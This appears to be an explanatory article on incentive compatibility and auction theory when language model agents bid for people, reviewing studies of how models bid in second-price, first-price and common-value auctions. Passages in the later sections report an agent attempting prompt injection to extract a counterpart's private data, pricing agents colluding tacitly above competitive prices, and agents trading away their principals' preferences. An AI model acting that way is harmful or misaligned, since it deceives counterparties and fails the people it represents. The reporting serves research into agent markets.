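# Incentive compatibility when the participants are language model agents

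## What incentive compatibility guarantees, and what it assumes about participants

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information. A seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a school district does not know which school a family likes best. Both have to ask, and people can give whatever answer serves them. Economists call a set of rules incentive-compatible when answering honestly serves each participant best. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in papers from 1972 and 1973, according to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026). Governments have since applied mechanism design to radio-spectrum auctions and school admissions.

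The classical theorems assume participants who know what they want and act on it. In 2026 some participants are software agents such as Meta's Muse, which can book, buy and negotiate for its user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). The theorems still hold when a language model writes the bid or the ranking, but their assumptions may no longer describe the participant.

### Mechanisms, types and messages

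In Novikov's notation, a mechanism $\Gamma = \langle M, g \rangle$ consists of $M$, the sets of messages that participants may send, and $g$, a function that turns everyone's messages into an outcome. In an auction, each message is a bid, and the outcome is a winner and a list of payments. A participant's type, $\theta_i$, is her private information, such as her value for the item or her true ranking of schools. Her utility $u_i(x, \theta_i)$ depends on the outcome $x$ and on her type.

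A message $m_i^*$ is a dominant strategy if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other participants send:

$$u_i(g(m_i^*, m_{-i}), \theta_i) \ge u_i(g(m_i, m_{-i}), \theta_i) \quad \text{for all } m_i, m_{-i}.$$

Here $m_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's messages. In a direct mechanism the messages are themselves reports of types, and a function $f$ maps the reported types to an outcome. Such a mechanism is strategy-proof when the honest report is a dominant strategy for every participant and every type:

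$$u_i(f(\theta_i, r_{-i}), \theta_i) \ge u_i(f(r_i, r_{-i}), \theta_i) \quad \text{for all } i, \theta_i, r_i, r_{-i}.$$

Here $r_i$ is any other report she could make, and $r_{-i}$ stands for the others' reports, honest or not. The misreport $r_i$ appears only inside $f$ because the participant can change what she reports but still judges the result by her true type.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker. Honesty has to be best on average over the types the others might have, given a probability distribution over those types:

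$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i) \mid \theta_i\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(f(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i) \mid \theta_i\right] \quad \text{for all } i, \theta_i, r_i.$$

The Bayesian inequality averages over the others' true types, so it also assumes that the others report honestly and that the participant has correct beliefs about how those types are distributed. One erratic bidder can therefore break the guarantee for everyone else. A strategy-proof mechanism avoids this problem because its inequality holds for every report the others might send.

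### Why honest bidding is dominant in a second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder privately submits one bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A winner's payoff is her value for the item minus the price, and a loser's payoff is zero. William Vickrey analysed the format in 1961, and it is still the standard example of a strategy-proof mechanism. Suppose Ana values the item at 10, Ben at 8 and Chloe at 5.

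Let $v$ be any one bidder's value for the item, and let $p$ be the highest bid among her rivals, which she does not know and cannot influence. If she bids above $p$, she gets the item at price $p$, and if she bids below $p$, she gets nothing. Her bid therefore determines only whether her payoff is $v - p$ or $0$.

Suppose first that $p$ is below $v$. A bid of $v$ wins and gives her a positive payoff of $v - p$. Any other bid above $p$ wins at the same price, while a bid below $p$ loses and gives her zero. Now suppose that $p$ is above $v$. Winning would mean paying more than the item is worth to her, so she does better to lose and get zero, which is the result of bidding $v$. If $p$ equals $v$, her payoff is zero whatever she bids. Bidding $v$ is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid in every case.

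If all three bid honestly, Ana faces $p = 8$, wins, and gains 2. Raising her bid to 100 would leave the price at 8, and lowering it to 7 would let Ben win. Ben faces $p = 10$, so he could win only by paying 10 for something worth 8 to him. Chloe could win only at a loss of 5. The proof also covers rivals who bid foolishly. If Ben bids 12, Ana's honest bid of 10 loses and she gains nothing, but outbidding him with 13 would lose her 2. If Ben bids 9.50, her honest bid still gains her 0.50, while a bid of 9 would gain her nothing.

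In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so Ana gains nothing by bidding her true value of 10. She would like to bid just above 8, but for that she has to guess what Ben will bid. Under the second-price rule she doesn't need to guess, because an honest bid never earns her less than another bid would. In a given auction, though, other bids often earn just as much. For example, when $p = 8$, bids of 9, 10 and 100 all earn Ana 2.

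### Matching, voting and the revelation principle

Some strategy-proof mechanisms work without money. In student-proposing deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools, no student can get a school she prefers by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other students submit. Lester Dubins and David Freedman, and separately Alvin Roth, proved this in the early 1980s, but the guarantee does not extend to the schools.

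Strategy-proofness is much harder to achieve in voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem (1973–1975) covers rules that choose one outcome from a finite set of three or more, where voters may hold any strict ranking of the outcomes and every outcome wins under some combination of ballots. As Novikov states it, such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her favourite. Any non-dictatorial rule under which each of three candidates can win therefore gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to misreport her ranking.

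Designers avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming that participants have only certain kinds of preferences. They assume that bidders in a second-price auction care only about getting the item and about money, and that students in a matching market care only about their own school. A third restriction is that the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her ideal. Say three people want the office at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. If the rule picks the median, the result is 20, and the person who wants 25 cannot raise it by claiming to want 40. If the rule picks the average, honest answers give 21, and she can raise the result to 25 by claiming to want 37.

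The revelation principle explains why theorists focus so much on honest reporting. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each bids half her value in equilibrium. Now suppose the bidders report their values to a computer, which halves each report and enters it as a first-price bid. A bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and then pays $r/2$, so her expected gain is $r(v - r/2)$, which is largest at $r = v$. Honesty is now optimal on average because the computer lowers her bid for her.

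The same construction works in general. If a mechanism has an equilibrium in which each participant's message depends only on her own type, then the direct mechanism $f(\theta) = g(m^*(\theta))$ produces the same outcomes and has an equilibrium in which everyone is honest. A designer who wants to know what any mechanism could achieve therefore only needs to consider direct mechanisms with an honest equilibrium. Novikov cautions that the direct mechanism may also have dishonest equilibria. The example also shows that Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker than strategy-proofness. A bidder with value 0.8 who learns that her rival has reported 0.2 would pay 0.4 if she reported honestly, but only 0.105 if she reported 0.21.

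### Five assumptions about participants

An experiment on language models can show that some bidder does not meet the assumptions of the second-price proof, but it cannot refute the proof. If a bidder does not meet them, the seller can no longer rely on the theorem.

Some of the hypotheses concern the organiser. Ana's auctioneer could invent a bid of 9.99 and charge her that without her ever finding out. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, whose work Novikov summarises, call a mechanism credible when the organiser cannot profit by breaking the rules in ways that participants cannot detect. The sealed second-price auction is not credible by this definition. Five other hypotheses concern the participants, and Ana's auction illustrates what each one does.

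Strategy-proofness assumes that preferences are fixed, since its inequality has the same true type on both sides. If Ana values an item at 10 when the catalogue describes it as vintage and at 7 when it describes the same item as used, she has no single true value to bid.

Incentive compatibility assumes that each participant picks her best message. Bidding her true value is Ana's dominant strategy in a second-price auction, but someone still has to work that out. If she mistakes the auction for a first-price one and lowers her bid to 7, Ben wins and pays 7, Ana misses a gain of 2, and the item goes to someone who values it less than she does.

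Incentive compatibility assumes that whoever sends the message serves the person whose payoff counts. Suppose Ben bids through a broker who earns a commission on every purchase. The broker bids 11, and Ben pays 10 for something worth 8 to him. Bidding honestly was the dominant strategy for Ben's payoff, but the broker was maximising his own commission.

The guarantee assumes that no one else controls a participant's message. Suppose the seller in a second-price auction finds a way to change Ben's bid from 8 to 9.99. Ben still loses and notices nothing, but Ana, who bid truthfully, pays 9.99 instead of 8.

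Incentive compatibility assumes that participants act separately. The inequality varies one report while holding the others fixed, so it doesn't cover joint deviations. If Ana and Ben agree that Ben will bid zero, Ana wins at Chloe's 5 and the pair has 3 to share. Ben gives up nothing, since his honest bid would have lost anyway. Auctioneers knew about such bidding rings long before language models existed.

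### Language model agents as participants

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a function from a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to a probability distribution over the next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the string, and repeats until it draws a token that ends the text. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define an AI agent as an autonomous software system that acts in digital environments for a human principal. When a language model drives the agent, some of the text the model writes takes effect as an action, such as a bid.

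In the theory, a participant's strategy is a function from her type to a message, $m_i = s_i(\theta_i)$. A language model agent's message is a random draw that depends on a good deal more:

$$m_i \sim F(\text{instructions from the principal}, \text{everything else in the context}).$$

The model's context can include the auction rules, the seller's listing, search results and messages from other agents. It includes the principal's type only to the extent that someone has described it in words. The model receives all of this as one string, and only its training leads it to give the principal's instructions more weight than a stranger's product page.

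Dütting and colleagues devised their abstraction for a different problem. In their token auction, advertisers bid for influence over the text a model writes, so the text is the outcome of the mechanism, not a message to it. The analysis assumes that advertisers report their models honestly and are strategic only in their bids, as Duetting and Zuo explain in *Mechanism design for large language models* (2025). Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that advertisers could easily manipulate the token auction by misreporting their models, and propose an auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Neither design settles whether a language model will bid honestly on someone's behalf.

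Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the fullest first-hand account of agents trading on people's behalf. Claude models bought and sold the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to sell, what to buy and at what price, and the answers became the agent's standing instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without checking back with the employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

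Haggling is not incentive-compatible, because a seller who opens with the lowest price she would accept will seldom get more than that. Project Deal is therefore evidence about the participants and does not apply any of the theorems. The technical standards for agents don't offer an alternative to haggling. They specify how an agent reaches a service, pays for it and proves its identity, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) finds no standard that determines who gets a resource when many agents want it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers using auctions to decide this. If somebody builds them, it will matter in practice whether the five assumptions hold.

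One assumption is that participants have fixed preferences. A person's tastes may be stable, but an agent has to reconstruct them from a short text. One Project Deal agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel with books, measured the gap. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61 percent of pairs. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for so short a conversation, though random rankings would agree on half the pairs. A strategy-proof matching rule that received such rankings would find good matches for the reported preferences, which differ somewhat from the principals' actual ones.

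An agent's reconstruction of its user's preferences may also change with the request. In *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, Moore and Moore (2026) tested shopping agents for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, working with a vendor, so the study has a clear commercial interest behind it. Asked to choose between two hairdryers, the agents took the cheaper one in 91 percent of runs. When the shopper mentioned fine or colour-treated hair, they took the more expensive one in 51 percent. That switch is defensible because the shopper had supplied new information. If an agent switched when the same need was only rephrased, the assumption would fail, because the agent would have no stable type to report.

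Choosing the best message takes skill, and Project Deal measured the effect of that skill in dollars. Anthropic ran extra copies of the market in which participants' agents were randomly assigned to Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market with a median price of $12. Participants rated both models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently did not notice their disadvantage. Both models date from 2025, and the exact amounts will have changed.

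A strategy-proof mechanism should close this kind of gap, because an agent that simply states its principal's value does as well as the most skilled negotiator. That is probably the best reason to want such mechanisms for agents. But the agent has to recognise that honesty is optimal, and people often fail to. Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026), in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, gave human subjects four procedures that lead to the same allocation under honest play. Efficiency was significantly higher in the only one that is obviously strategy-proof, a stricter property that makes it easier to see that honesty is safe. Language models add another difficulty because they sample their output, so an agent that usually bids 10 may bid 7 on the next run with the same instructions.

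Whether the agent serves its principal is harder to observe. Moore and Moore found that Muse almost always starts a product search in Meta's own catalogue and takes at most 50 options from it. The company that built the agent therefore has a large influence on what it sees first. This does not show that Muse favours Meta over the shopper, and Constantin reports that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. An agent can also fail its principal by being too generous to other participants. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), recounts that some of the more cooperative agents in Anthropic's book market deliberately accepted books lower on their principal's list so that everyone would get one. In a strategy-proof mechanism, generosity at the principal's expense is still a misreport, though the employees in this case may well have approved, since the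 event was meant to give everybody a summer read.

Language model agents differ most from human bidders in their control over the messages they send, because anything they read is an input to those messages. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. 凤凰网, which relays a *Financial Times* article, describes more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School conducted. In one of them, an agent tried prompt injection to make its counterpart reveal private information, though a single attempt doesn't show how common this is. Plain persuasion may be enough. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that company employees goaded a Claude shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

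Meta requires users to approve each Muse purchase separately, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). This safeguard would stop a manipulated agent from buying something absurd, but it would not have helped Ana. Ben's bid raised her price but lost, so he had no purchase to approve.

The remaining assumption is that participants act separately, but agents resemble one another more than people do. Moore and Moore compared four shopping agents over 11,307 runs. When one of them picked a product, at least one of the others picked it too 73 percent of the time. Honesty stays dominant in a second-price auction however alike the bidders' values are, so similarity does harm only when agents depart from honesty in similar ways. Novikov notes that language models that set prices arrive at prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. The classical definitions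 of robustness to coalitions do not cover this, because the agents never communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion in experiments with swarms of Claude agents.

A shared habit could have the same effect without any strategy behind it. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe all use the same model, and that it tends to bid four fifths of the value its principal states. The bids are then 8, 6.4 and 4. Ana still wins, but she pays 6.4 instead of the 8 she would have paid with honest bidding, so the seller receives 1.6 less even though the agents never communicated.

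## Do language models bid truthfully in auctions?

At least one language model shades every bid by a similar share. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, bids 88 percent of its value on average in second-price auctions. Several newer models bid their value almost to the cent.

The value of exact bidding depends on whether researchers want to know how markets will behave once agents do the bidding or want a cheap substitute for human subjects. If agents bid their exact value, a seller who expects them at her auction can rely on the second-price theorem. An economist who wants to predict human bidding learns little from the same agents, because people in laboratory auctions usually bid more than their value.

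### Simulated people and working agents

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argue for using language models as experimental subjects because a model trained on human writing is an implicit model of humans. They call this simulated subject *Homo silicus*, and an experimenter can give it money, information and preferences and record what it chooses. When they ran versions of several well-known experiments on language models, the results were qualitatively similar to those from humans.

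AucArena, a benchmark that Jiangjie Chen and colleagues built in 2023, tests models as competing bidders. In its standard setting, which *Shachi* (2025) describes, three agents bid for ten items in open ascending auctions and must decide how to divide their money among the items. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) reports that AucArena revealed large gaps in ability between models. But a bidder can do well in these auctions without revealing its true value, so the rankings don't measure how far any model is from bidding truthfully.

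Later work has studied markets of agents for their own sake. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) tested models in repeated electricity auctions where both buyers and sellers bid. When every trader was a language model, the sellers gradually pushed prices above the equilibrium level. This matters to anyone planning to run such a market with agents, whether or not human traders would do the same.

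### Five models in seven auctions

*Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison between models and people. The September 2025 version concluded that GPT-4's bidding agrees with the experimental literature on humans. A September 2026 revision, which adds more models and a common measure, concludes that model bidders do not replicate human behaviour, although some have difficulty with the same auctions as people.

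The revision tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, three large models that answer without extended reasoning. It also tests GPT-5-mini, a model from August 2025 that reasons at length before it answers, and Llama-3-8B, a small model with open weights.

Laboratory economists cannot observe what a prize is worth to a subject, so they assign the value themselves, a technique known as induced values. They tell a subject that the prize is worth, say, 31 dollars to her, and if she wins they pay her 31 dollars minus the price. Shah and colleagues did the same with models, though without real money. Each prompt gave the rules, the bidder's value and an instruction to maximise expected profit. Three copies of the same model bid against one another through separate calls, and each wrote a short plan before bidding. Most auctions were one-off, with no feedback from earlier ones.

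Four of the five assumptions about participants are unlikely to fail in this design, because the value is a number in the prompt, the bidder has no principal with other interests, nobody tampers with the text, and the copies can't communicate. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a bidder picks its best message.

The seven auctions differ in what bidders know and how they bid. Two are sealed auctions, one first-price and one second-price, in which each bidder has a private value drawn independently between 0 and 49. Three more use affiliated values, where each bidder's value is the sum of a shared component and a personal one. A bidder still knows exactly what the prize is worth to her, but if her value is high, she can expect her rivals to have high values too. One of these three is a sealed second-price auction. The other two are ascending clock auctions, in which the price rises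 by 50 cents at a time and each bidder stays or leaves. The last bidder remaining pays the price at which the runner-up left. Bidders are told when a rival leaves in the open clock auction but not in the closed one.

In the remaining two auctions, one first-price and one second-price, the prize has a common value, meaning it is worth the same to every bidder. That value is between 20 and 29, but each bidder sees only an estimate, which can be off by up to 20 in either direction.

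To compare the formats, Shah and colleagues use a scaled deviation:

$$\Delta = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|b - b^*|}{\mathbb{E}[b^*]}$$

Here $b$ is the actual bid and $b^*$ is the bid that theory prescribes. In the second-price and clock auctions with private or affiliated values, $b^*$ is the bidder's value. In the first-price auction with $N$ bidders and private values distributed uniformly from zero, it is $\frac{N-1}{N}$ of the bidder's value, or two thirds when there are three bidders. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have values of 10, 8 and 5 in a second-price auction and bid 9, 8 and 4. Their bids differ from their values by 1, 0 and 1, and their values sum to 23, so the scaled deviation is 2/23, or 8.7 percent. For common values, the measure divides by the spread of the equilibrium bids instead, so those percentages are not comparable with the rest.

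Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human benchmarks by simulating individual bids that match the averages, regressions and frequencies published in older laboratory studies. For example, John Kagel and Dan Levin reported in 1993 that 67 percent of bids in their second-price auctions were above value, 27 percent at value and 6 percent below. Simulated bids that fit these results have a scaled deviation of 5.6 percent, but the published figures are also consistent with anything from 4.5 to 6.8 percent.

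The scaled deviations, in percent, are as follows. A dash marks cells with fewer than ten usable bids.

| Auction | Humans | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 53.1 | 1.4 |
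| Open clock, affiliated values | 3.5 | 5.7 | – | 0.8 | – | – |
| Closed clock, affiliated values | 5.8 | – | 1.3 | 0.5 | – | – |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 40.6 | 32.3 | 14.8 |

### Models bid too low where people bid too high

No model's score falls within the human range in more than two of the five auctions with private or affiliated values. Similar scores can also come from different behaviour. In the private-value first-price auction, humans score 24.8 percent and GPT-4o scores 27.6 percent. The human figure comes from auctions with five bidders, where the equilibrium bid is four fifths of value. According to the paper's appendix, people bid close to their full value, and bidding exactly that would score 25 percent. GPT-4o had two rivals, so its equilibrium bid was two thirds of value. Always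 bidding 85 percent of value would then score 27.5 percent, so GPT-4o probably bids about 15 percent below value.

The direction of the errors matters more to a seller. In the private-value second-price auction, about 92 percent of untruthful human bids were too high. Of the bids that missed the true value by more than 2 percent, 81 percent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, with about two thirds of its errors too high. Under affiliated values, all five models mostly bid too low, while 80 percent of human errors were again too high. An auction house that used GPT-4o to forecast revenue from human bidders would therefore expect less than truthful bidding would bring in, while the human evidence suggests revenue would be higher than that.

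The plans that models write before bidding suggest why they bid low. In one auction that Zhu and colleagues recorded, GPT-4o had a value of 34 dollars, planned to "bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win", and bid 33.90. That reasoning would suit a first-price auction, where a lower bid means a lower price. GPT-4o barely changed its bids when the payment rule changed, bidding on average 82 percent of its value in first-price auctions and 88 percent in both second-price and third-price auctions. In a third-price auction with three bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium bid is twice the bidder's value.

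Shading costs the bidder little. In a second-price auction against two honest rivals whose values are spread evenly from zero upwards, a bidder who bids a fraction $k$ of her value expects to earn $3k^2 - 2k^3$ times what she would earn by bidding honestly. At $k = 0.88$, she gives up only 4 percent. If all three bidders shade this much, the seller loses 12 percent of her revenue. Because the bidder loses so little, the principal of a GPT-4o agent might never notice the shading.

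Feedback didn't help GPT-4o either. When Shah and colleagues let it play 15 rounds and see all the earlier bids, its average error in second-price auctions was 13 percent in the first five rounds and 14 percent in the last five, a difference that chance could easily explain.

These averages depend on the model's randomness setting and the prompt. GPT-4o's score in the private-value second-price auction was 8.7 percent at the standard randomness setting, 14.8 percent at a lower one and 12.9 percent at a higher one. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in repeated first-price auctions, switching from one prompt to another moved bids from nearly full value to well below it.

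### Do models find the same auctions difficult?

A designer choosing between two auctions may not need exact error sizes if a model can show which one people will find harder. Shah and colleagues therefore ranked the five auctions with private or affiliated values by scaled deviation, once for humans and once for each model. GPT-4o's ranking matches the human ranking on eight of the ten pairs of auctions, so Kendall's rank correlation is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.60. Both mismatched pairs include the closed clock. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reach 0.67 on the four auctions for which they produced enough bids.

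With only five auctions, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.60 or more about 12 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues resampled the bids and redrew the human benchmark, and GPT-4o's correlation stayed positive in every draw. This rules out noisy bids as the explanation, but the sample is still only five auctions. Comparisons between specific auction formats are more convincing. People deviate 4.4 times as much in private-value first-price auctions as in second-price ones, and for the three large models without extended reasoning the ratio is between 2.5 and 9. GPT-4o and people both bid more accurately in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones.

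Shah and colleagues also tested eBay-style auctions, a setting closer to everyday commerce. On eBay, a bidder enters a maximum and the site bids for her, going only as high as needed to keep her in the lead. The auction ends at a fixed time, and many people wait until the last moment to bid so that rivals can't respond. Amazon's early auctions extended the deadline whenever a late bid came in, and Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels found far less last-minute bidding there.

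The simulated version had three GPT-4o bidders and ten bidding periods. Under a fixed deadline, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions (63 percent). When a late bid could extend the auction, this happened in 2 of 30 (7 percent). The effect is large and in the right direction, but the prompt said the auction was on eBay. GPT-4o was presumably trained on a good deal of text about how people bid there, so it may have been repeating a well-known habit rather than responding to the rule.

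Shah and colleagues suggest that designers first test many auction formats on several models, then test the promising ones on human subjects. Only the human tests can show how large the errors are. The GPT-4o experiments cost less than 400 dollars, compared with roughly 15,000 dollars for a comparable human study. John Horton, a co-author, co-founded a company that develops AI for market research, but the revised paper makes only modest claims for the method.

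### The winner's curse

A bidder in a common-value auction has to work out what she could infer from winning. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) explains this with an example in which two people each know only how much money is in their own wallet. An auctioneer takes both wallets and sells them together in a second-price auction. Suppose each wallet is equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 100. Ana's holds 40 and Ben's holds 30. Each expects the other's wallet to hold 50, so Ana bids 90 and Ben bids 80. Ana wins and pays 80 for wallets that contain 70.

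She ignored what outbidding Ben implies about his wallet. If he reasons as she does, she wins only when his wallet holds less than her 40, and then it holds 20 on average, not 50. Economists call such losses the winner's curse, and have observed it when companies bid for drilling rights, publishers for books and baseball teams for free agents.

GPT-4o is also subject to the winner's curse. In first-price common-value auctions, the winner lost $2.54 on average with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. Losses grow with more bidders because the highest of seven estimates is usually further above the true value than the highest of four. Kagel and Levin found the same pattern in people, whose losses grew from $1.68 to $3.68. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o winners earned $1.30 on average with four bidders, about broke even with five, and lost almost $3 with six or seven.

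GPT-4o could have avoided these losses more easily than Ana. In the set-up Shah and colleagues describe, the prize is always worth at least 20, so a bidder who never bids more than 20 can't lose money. Most of the estimates were also useless. Since an estimate can be off by 20 in either direction, any estimate between 9 and 40 is equally compatible with every value from 20 to 29, and more than three quarters of estimates fall in that range. A bidder who raises her bid because her estimate is 38 instead of 25 is responding to noise.

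The same feature complicates the result for GPT-5-mini, which deviated by 30 percent in the first-price auction and 15 percent in the second-price auction. The paper's appendix gives a standard equilibrium formula for the first-price auction, but it holds only for estimates well inside the range of possible values. When the range is 20 to 29 and the error can be 20, no estimate qualifies. Part of the 30 percent may therefore come from using the formula where it doesn't hold. GPT-4o's losses don't depend on any such formula.

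*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents in common-value auctions against simulated rivals. Both shaded their bids somewhat, but not enough to escape the winner's curse when their estimates were high. Unlike GPT-4o in the private-value auctions, they improved when they saw the results of earlier rounds. The study also found that equilibrium bidding may stop being the best response when the rivals are language models that bid aggressively. Bayesian incentive compatibility is similarly fragile because it also depends on how the other participants behave.

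### Newer models bid almost exactly at equilibrium

GPT-5-mini made almost no errors in the sealed auctions with private values. All of its first-price bids and 99 percent of its second-price bids were within 2 percent of the equilibrium bid. This makes it a poor stand-in for a person, because a researcher can't learn which auctions confuse people from a simulated subject that rarely makes mistakes. Its rank correlation with humans is −0.33, but that figure is based on differences as small as 0.1 percent versus 0.2 percent.

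Other experiments had similar results. In a 2024 study cited in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), Kitadai and colleagues found that agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical optimum than to human results. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes simulated asset markets in which models traded near fundamental value and produced smaller bubbles than people do, though it also cites a study that found human-like limits to their rationality. Models also vary less than people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that human answers often form several groups, while a model's answers usually cluster around a single peak.

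GPT-5-mini is much closer than GPT-4o to the participant that the theorems describe. Its bids would also do well against weaker opponents. If two rivals in a first-price auction both bid 85 percent of values spread evenly from 0 to 49, a bid of $b$ wins with a probability proportional to $b^2$. For a bidder with value $v$, the expected profit is then proportional to $b^2(v-b)$, which is still largest when $b$ is two thirds of $v$.

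In the clock auctions, however, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but failed to complete the procedure, which requires an answer at every price. Shah and colleagues recorded no bids from it. In a real auction, a bidder that did not respond to the clock would presumably lose, even if it could explain the right strategy.

Shah and colleagues found that models bid too low, but they tested mostly models from 2024, and the finding does not hold for stronger ones. Zhu and colleagues ran the private-value second-price auction with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. With the standard rules, the average error was about 3 cents on values of up to 49 dollars, compared with about 3.20 dollars for their four older models. Many of the newer models' plans contain a formal proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. A proof was the main argument in 55 percent of GPT-5's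 plans and in at most 1.2 percent of any older model's plans.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and reports that they bid approximately truthfully in second-price auctions. The panel, which includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, is broader than those in the other studies. However, the strongest models completed only one trial per condition, so the results are better evidence for the general trend than for any exact error rate.

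The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and will very likely bid at least as accurately when a prompt describes a standard second-price auction. This is less certain under rules they have not seen before.

### Has the model worked out the answer or remembered it?

Textbooks and lecture notes often explain that bidders in a second-price auction should bid their value, and this advice is almost certainly in every large model's training data. A model could therefore bid perfectly by recognising the auction and recalling the advice. A model that did this would fail in a new auction with the same incentives but an unfamiliar description.

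Zhu and colleagues have the best evidence for this explanation. Without changing the auction, they reworded the second-price rule to describe a "price to win" that depends on the other bids, rather than mentioning the second-highest bid. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the standard wording, but its average error rose to 8.70 dollars under the new one. In 145 of its plans, nearly all in this condition, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which was the wrong auction. Values averaged 24.50 dollars, so a bidder who always followed the first-price formula and bid two thirds of her value would miss by about 8.20 dollars. Sonnet 5 must therefore have applied that formula almost every time.

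Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse, its average error rising from 12 cents to 2.24 dollars. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected, so recognizing a familiar text can't fully explain their results. It also can't explain why newer models do better than older ones, because GPT-4o's training data must have covered second-price auctions too, and it still bid 88 percent of its value. Some of the improvement presumably comes from longer reasoning, although Zhu and colleagues point out that they can't identify the cause from their comparison.

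Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave small models a bidding problem in which winners paid their own bids. Each model saw its value for the item and a menu of five or seven bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. For example, a bidder with a value of 50 might learn that a bid of 30 wins 60 percent of the time and a bid of 40 wins 90 percent. The lower bid is better because its expected profit is 0.6 × 20 = 12, compared with 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the higher bid. The chances came from real eBay closing prices and a simulated advertising market, so no model could have memorised the best bid, though simple arithmetic was enough to find it.

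The six models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters each, chose only slightly better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They did much better when given 768 tokens for reasoning, but their wrong answers still lost them 7 to 17 percent of the profit that exact calculation would have earned on the eBay problems. These wrong answers tended to be the highest bid on the menu, whereas GPT-4o bid low in second-price auctions. Arithmetic errors were rarely the cause, and often a model wrote down the value of the best option and then chose another one.

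The five models that Khaleti and colleagues tested closed between 91 and 100 percent of the gap between answering at once and using the calculator when they could reason for up to 4,096 tokens. For four of them, the extra reasoning cost about a cent per decision or less. A small model can therefore solve an unfamiliar bidding problem if its operator pays for enough reasoning. However, the prompt stated the formula for expected profit, so the models didn't have to work out the incentives themselves.

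Auctions that change over time remain harder for agents. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* has agents compete in repeated auctions where offers have several attributes and preferences shift partway through. Some agents bid at cost, leaving no margin, others gave up, and many were slow to adjust after the shift. One-off tests with a known answer don't reveal these failures. To predict how agents will behave in her auction, a seller should test them on the exact rules her platform will show them, using the models and reasoning limits that bidders are likely to choose.

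## Simpler formats and clearer explanations

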